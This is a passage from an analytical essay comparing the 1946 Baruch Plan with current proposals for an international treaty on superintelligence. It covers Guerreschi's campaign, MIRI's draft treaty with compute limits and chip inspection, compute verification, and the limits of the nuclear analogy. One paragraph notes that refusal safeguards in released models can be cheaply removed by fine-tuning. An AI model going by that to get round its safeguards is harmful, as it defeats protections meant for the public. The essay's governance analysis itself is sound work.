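He blames the 1946 plan's failure on the veto. His main change is to have a constituent assembly write the treaty, in place of ordinary negotiation between states. The model is the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787. In the 2024 version, as few as seven diverse states would agree on the assembly's mandate and election rules. They would then invite all the others, but the United States and China could join only together. Richer, more populous and more powerful states would have more votes, at least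 until poorer countries had caught up in literacy and internet access.

Baruch wanted to stop a great power from vetoing its own punishment after it had signed, whereas Guerreschi wants to stop one from blocking the treaty while others are still drafting it. An assembly could do that, but it couldn't make a great power sign. Guerreschi accepts that both AI superpowers would eventually have to take part, so either could still defeat the treaty by staying out. The assembly also doesn't address inspection or Stalin's determination to have his own bomb, which did more than the veto to defeat Baruch's plan.

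Guerreschi also overstates the plan's scope, calling it "nothing less than a federal and democratic world government", although the Authority would have governed only atomic energy. He describes the Soviet counterproposal as similar, but it kept the veto and left the form of control vague.

Guerreschi's 2024 proposal did follow Baruch in one important respect, because the new organisation would have developed the technology itself. Its global laboratory would have worked mainly on AI that humans could control, but would also have run a sizeable research programme on safe superintelligence in case it needed to develop it before a competitor did. Guerreschi expected the organisation and its laboratory together to cost at least $15 billion.

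By 2026 Guerreschi had changed his goal to a treaty that would reliably prevent superintelligence, and he had also changed his strategy. In January 2025 he had written that the world could not rely on the United States and China to define the treaty. A year later he wrote that the outcome was "all in the hands of two men", Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and that the task was to persuade Trump to lead a treaty with Xi.

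The campaign, called "The Deal of the Century", targets about a dozen people who might influence Trump, among them Vice President JD Vance, Altman and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The coalition has profiled them in a memo of more than 350 pages. Part of the pitch is that Trump was born on 14 June 1946, the day Baruch spoke. The coalition is small. Guerreschi reports ten member organisations, more than 40 advisers and $60,000 in funding, and was seeking another $150,000 to $400,000.

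Guerreschi also lists prominent people who he says have called for or endorsed the Baruch model, while making clear that they are not members. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio called the plan "an important avenue to explore", but Guerreschi says only that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the British AI official Ian Hogarth referred to it. The list is therefore better evidence that the plan is well known than that these people support a treaty based on it.

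### A draft treaty that would halt development

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have written a far more detailed proposal. Their full draft treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and they presented a shorter version at a conference in 2026. They think superintelligence built with methods like today's could cause human extinction and want to postpone it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe.

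The draft limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the leading edge in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.

To enforce these limits, governments would find existing AI chips and track new ones. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site open to inspectors. This threshold is set so that a hidden cluster below it would be too slow to be useful. On the proposal's assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴.

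That protection would weaken if research continued. The authors cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years it would be 1/27 of what it was, and the 16-chip limit would have to drop below one chip to give the same protection. The draft therefore also bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

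The MIRI draft differs most sharply from Baruch's plan on who may do the dangerous work. Baruch's Authority would have taken over that work and led the world in atomic research, whereas the draft forbids the equivalent work to everyone, including the new international body. One reason is that civilian atomic power in 1946 depended on fuel from dangerous plants, so somebody had to run them, but people can keep using existing AI models without training more powerful ones. The draft does allow for a closely monitored international development project later, as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

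The draft also lets companies keep their chips, subject to inspection. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had rejected that kind of arrangement for uranium.

The MIRI group moved away from Baruch's position on voting between drafts of its treaty. An earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The later draft gives the United States and China each a veto.

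| Proposal | Who does the dangerous work | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The Authority owns or manages it | No veto over punishment |
| Guerreschi, 2024 | A global laboratory | Weighted votes in the assembly that writes the treaty |
| If Anyone Builds It, 2025 | Nobody, above the training limits | Majority of a 15-member council for most decisions |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Nobody, above the training limits | Agreement of all council members, at first the United States and China |

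Under the later draft, a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of every council member, so either country could block an inspection of itself, and Baruch would have objected to that. But the draft also allows any member to act alone against a violator as a last resort, including by military force, citing the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The American delegation suggested using the same article in July 1946. Acting alone would get around the veto, but it would risk war between the two countries whose cooperation the treaty depends on.

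### Later nuclear models

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites many nuclear precedents. It models its preamble on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while sharing peaceful uses. It draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, for inspection, and on SALT and later American-Soviet treaties for monitoring and limits. It also cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 for its secrecy rules. But neither Baruch nor the Acheson-Lilienthal Report appears among the precedents. The omission fits the paper's purpose, because it uses precedents to show that countries can put similar measures into practice, and no country ever carried out Baruch's plan.

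In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher cited arms control treaties, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals to answer people who think regulating AI development is "totally crazy". Zaidi and Dafoe's history can serve the same purpose, but Scher's examples are stronger evidence because governments signed those agreements and put them into effect.

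In 2026, Miotti similarly cited nuclear non-proliferation instead of the Baruch Plan, which his organisation had written about two years earlier. He noted that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Non-proliferation is not the only reason for that, since the nuclear powers kept their weapons and deterred one another.

Even the more modest models have met resistance. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) found no political will to create an AI agency anywhere near as elaborate as the IAEA. The UN Secretary-General welcomed the idea of an AI agency in 2023, but the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention one.

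AI 2040's *Plan A*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, instead recommends a deal under which the United States, China and other countries go on developing AI, but slowly and with all research made public. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives only in 2040, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and each side can destroy the other's compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. *Plan A* calls this balance "mutually assured compute destruction", a name that comes from the Cold War doctrine of deterrence. The idea also has something in common with the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, whose consultants wanted to spread atomic plants among countries to keep a strategic balance.

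## How well does the comparison with AI hold?

Atomic energy in 1946 and AI in 2026 resemble each other most in their politics. In both cases, rival powers compete over a complex, fast-moving science, many influential people think it could threaten humanity's existence, and nobody is sure what it will do. Zaidi and Dafoe chose to study the Baruch Plan partly for these reasons. The technologies differ much more, and some of the differences affect parts of the plan that depended on uranium's physical properties.

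### What there is to control

The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants could propose controls that began at the mines because an atomic bomb requires uranium or thorium. The closest equivalent for AI is compute. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that effective governance has mostly concentrated on physical assets. Vermeer thinks a nuclear-style international structure may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on hardware that governments can monitor. Training a leading model meets the last two conditions today, but running a copy of a finished model often does not.

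The main weakness in comparing compute with uranium is that anyone who has the file containing a trained model's weights, the numbers it has learned, can copy the model. Uranium is finite, as Horowitz and Kahn point out in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Klyman and Piliero write in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2024) that outsiders can fairly easily notice a country moving reactors, fuel or centrifuges across borders, but can do very little to stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Controlling compute could therefore slow the making of new frontier models, but it could not recall one that had already spread.

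Ideas are even harder to contain. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and the consultants assumed that the basic science would spread anyway. They could tolerate this because a physicist with the right ideas still needed ore and enormous plants. In AI, better ideas reduce the amount of hardware a developer needs, so limits on compute weaken as research advances. Control of uranium mines would also have weakened as prospectors found more ore, but no discovery in physics let anyone build a bomb without nuclear material.

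### Who holds the technology

In 1946 the US government owned every atomic bomb and every plant that could make one, so Baruch could offer to hand them over, subject to Congress's approval. Private companies now do most AI development. Colin Kahl writes in Foreign Affairs that American companies have roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies have around 10 per cent. An agreement between the US and Chinese governments would have to bind these companies through national law, and would need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services.

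The United States would also give up more by limiting AI than it would have under the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI is already a major economic technology, while the economic value of atomic energy was unclear in the 1940s. A limit on AI would therefore face opponents with a lot of money at stake, and the Baruch Plan had few of those.

In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. This is sensible up to a point, because a government that cannot inspect its own companies cannot promise a rival that they will comply. But domestic law did not make international agreement easier in 1946. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act that summer, and its secrecy rules made it harder to share information abroad.

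### How visible the danger is

When Baruch spoke, everyone in his audience knew what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima. People who worry about superintelligence have to rely on forecasts, experiments and much smaller incidents, and they face open disbelief. *Trust, but P(verify)*, a 2026 essay by Panda and James McKeon, mentions both calls to "pace" frontier AI and the complaint that such fears are "becoming a panic".

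Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it is too simple to say the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the people involved believed they could not stop it, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to set up. Stalin's response supports her point, because he saw what the bomb could do and ordered a crash programme to get one. A visible AI disaster might likewise frighten some governments into cooperation while showing others how powerful the technology was.

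Shared worry has so far been enough to get the United States and China talking about AI without such a disaster. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes the results of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026. In their separate accounts of the meeting, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", and the United States announced a regular dialogue on "Super Intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents. This is the kind of direct approach that Stimson wanted in 1945. But the agreement has no way to verify or enforce compliance and does not limit what either country may build, so Lonergan does not count it as arms control.

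### How much warning a violation would give

Baruch estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might need about a year to build a bomb. The equivalent period for AI could be far shorter. Suppose a country abandons a treaty like the MIRI draft, which would leave chips with their owners, and takes over a data centre containing 100,000 H100 chips. At the draft's figure of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, the data centre would perform about 10²⁰ operations per second. It would reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in roughly three hours, and a training run a hundred times larger would take about 12 days.

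These figures understate how long a violator would need, because preparing data and testing a model also take time. A model just above the limit would not be superintelligent, since developers had already passed that level in 2025. Even so, there would be only weeks or months of warning, and the violator could copy the finished model as often as it liked, while a country with one bomb would have to build each additional one. Baruch's fear that the United Nations would decide too slowly is therefore more reasonable for AI than for the bomb.

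A treaty could provide a longer warning by requiring countries to dismantle or disperse chips instead of just monitoring them. Countries would lose far more that way, because the same chips run the AI services that people already use.

### Whether safe uses can be separated from dangerous ones

The closest thing in AI to denatured fuel is a model that its developer has trained to refuse dangerous requests. But Klyman and Piliero report that people can remove such safeguards easily and cheaply by "fine-tuning", or training the model a little further on new data. If a developer releases the weights, the model's safeguards may therefore give much less protection than denaturing, which would probably have taken at least a year to undo.

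Critics of the nuclear comparison often argue that atomic energy has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, while AI has none. Röhrlich replies that the nuclear line was the product of political, legal and technical negotiation. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on disagreements about where it lay. The 1946 consultants had to draw their own line, and a limit on the computation used to train AI would be another such line.

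Röhrlich's reply only partly answers the objection. Nuclear negotiators could at least argue over quantities with a known connection to a bomb. The IAEA, for instance, tries to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The amount of computation used to train an AI model is only a rough guide to what the model can do, and the relationship changes every year. Negotiators would have to keep revising any limit on training computation, and each revision would give the parties another chance to disagree.

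### Which causes of the 1946 failure recur?

In their 2025 RAND study *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, Boudreaux and colleagues compare the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to Hatz, they argue that the NPT became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both saw an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading further. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" would mean and how they would benefit from restraint.

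The contrast is useful, but the NPT did not treat countries equally. Five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to pursue disarmament, while the rest promised not to acquire any. An agreement can lock in an advantage and still succeed, provided the disadvantaged countries get something in return or lack the means to proceed without an agreement. The Soviet Union had the means in 1946, as China does now. A treaty that limited China to its present share of compute would face the same objection as Baruch's plan. A treaty that the United States and China both accepted, and then pressed on everyone else, would be more like the NPT.

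The NPT has a reasonable record. Vermeer recalls that President Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and counts only ten that have ever acquired them. But the wider nuclear order is now under strain. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. That spring, the NPT's review conference ended without consensus for the third time in a row.

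It is also uncertain whether AI rivals would ever reach the kind of balance that made the NPT possible. Once a country can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that if a small lead might turn into permanent dominance, the country that is ahead has little reason to let its rival monitor its work. Either side could therefore refuse an AI agreement, whereas in 1946 the leading power made the offer and the weaker one refused it.

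Heather Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, finds that states have often given up weapons they no longer needed but almost never weapons they still valued. In 1946 Stalin would not give up even the prospect of a bomb, though he did not yet have one. His refusal weakens an argument that supporters of a ban on superintelligence could make, that no government would have to surrender anything because nobody has it yet.

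The problem of stages, which Wallace had raised with Truman, looks easier today. The United States and China both have advanced models and large data centres, so they could declare their chips on the same day. Some imbalance would remain, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and a full Chinese declaration would show it how well those restrictions were working. China would have good reason to want the restrictions relaxed before it declared its chips, and the United States would have good reason to want the declaration first.

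Enforcement against a great power is no easier now than it was in 1946. The other parties would still have to decide whether to fight, as Lippmann warned at the time. Both of today's AI powers have nuclear weapons, so an attack on a data centre would risk nuclear retaliation, which an attack on a Soviet reactor in 1946 would not have done.

### What checking compute could change

New ways of checking compute might ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that helped to defeat the 1946 talks. Daley describes an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and allow monitoring of it. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for site access if something looked wrong. Some chips might also use cryptography to prove how their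 owners had used them without revealing the details of the training.

The consultants objected that inspectors have to guess at a government's intentions. A data centre presents the same difficulty as a mine or a reactor, since its chips can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. Such records, if reliable, would let inspectors see what the chips had done. Large data centres and their power supplies are already visible from outside, so declaring them would reveal less than a survey of Soviet mines would have.

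But the records would cover only declared chips. They could not stop a stolen model from spreading or help much against a method that needed far less compute. Daley also warns that solving one problem can worsen another. Better analysis of the records would catch more violations, but it would also let each side infer more of the other's secrets. If the parties restricted the records to protect those secrets, they would be less certain that nobody was cheating, and opponents at home could use that doubt to demand more access.

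Daley acknowledges that even a perfect verification system would not give Washington or Beijing a reason to accept limits. Panda and McKeon similarly judge that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and the 1946 talks fit that judgement. But satellites helped the later arms talks, and checking compute could help in the same way if both governments already wanted an agreement but feared cheating or espionage.

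Panda and McKeon also warn that writers on AI often treat IAEA safeguards and arms control treaties as the same model. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, while arms control treaties let rival states check each other's compliance with agreed limits. A bargain between the United States and China would be a form of arms control, so the IAEA's record is little evidence of whether it would work.

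### Is the comparison useful anyway?

Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. Hatz reviewed 43 English-language works that focus on AI risk or governance, draw explicitly on nuclear history or theory, and make recommendations. Hatz found that their authors use the nuclear case to open ambitious proposals to discussion, borrow concepts such as deterrence, and identify policies that would fail. On this view, learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is valuable in itself.

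The method shows how researchers use the comparison, but not how often they are right. The sample included only works that drew lessons from nuclear history, so it favours people who already thought there were lessons to draw.

Several critics think the comparison does harm. Horowitz and Kahn argue that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Panda and LaRoche wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a powerful general tool that its users can improve. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) quotes that passage and adds that the heads of a few AI companies make release decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons still finds the comparison helpful on this point, because an American president can also order a nuclear launch alone. Gibbons mainly criticises talk of a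 new Manhattan Project, which appeared in a 2024 recommendation to Congress for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI.

These criticisms are strong reasons not to copy nuclear institutions, but they matter much less when asking why the Baruch Plan failed, because fear of inspection and distrust of a leader's offer do not depend on the properties of uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that the plan is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the result. They therefore recommend learning more from how the participants formed beliefs and made decisions than from the outcome. The plan's failure alone is a poor argument that control of AI will fail. It is better to ask whether a particular cause of that failure, such as inspection that exposes targets, is present again.

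### Does a stark choice win support?

Baruch's opening line was memorable, but his language is probably not why his proposals won ten votes in the Commission with none against. Most of the ten governments were already close to the United States, and the speech did not persuade the Soviet Union, whose agreement mattered most.

The demand to remove the veto probably did more damage than the line about the quick and the dead. Once Baruch had called punishment the heart of the plan, any compromise on the veto would have looked like a retreat on survival, and Gromyko could focus on the part of the plan that was easiest to refuse. But an alternative remained, because the American delegation's own paper on self-defence offered a way around the veto.

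Urgent language also makes it harder to agree on verification. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that no scientist had calculated either number. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept. The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban and signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. A campaigner who says that one hidden training run could end humanity will find it hard to accept any such compromise. Refusing may be correct if the campaigner is right, but it means asking for the intrusive inspection that rivals are least likely to allow.

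Stark language can also support the case for racing to build AI. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that equating AI with nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind the arms race. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins." Someone who believes that has as much reason to hurry as Baruch did, but will hurry to build the technology first.
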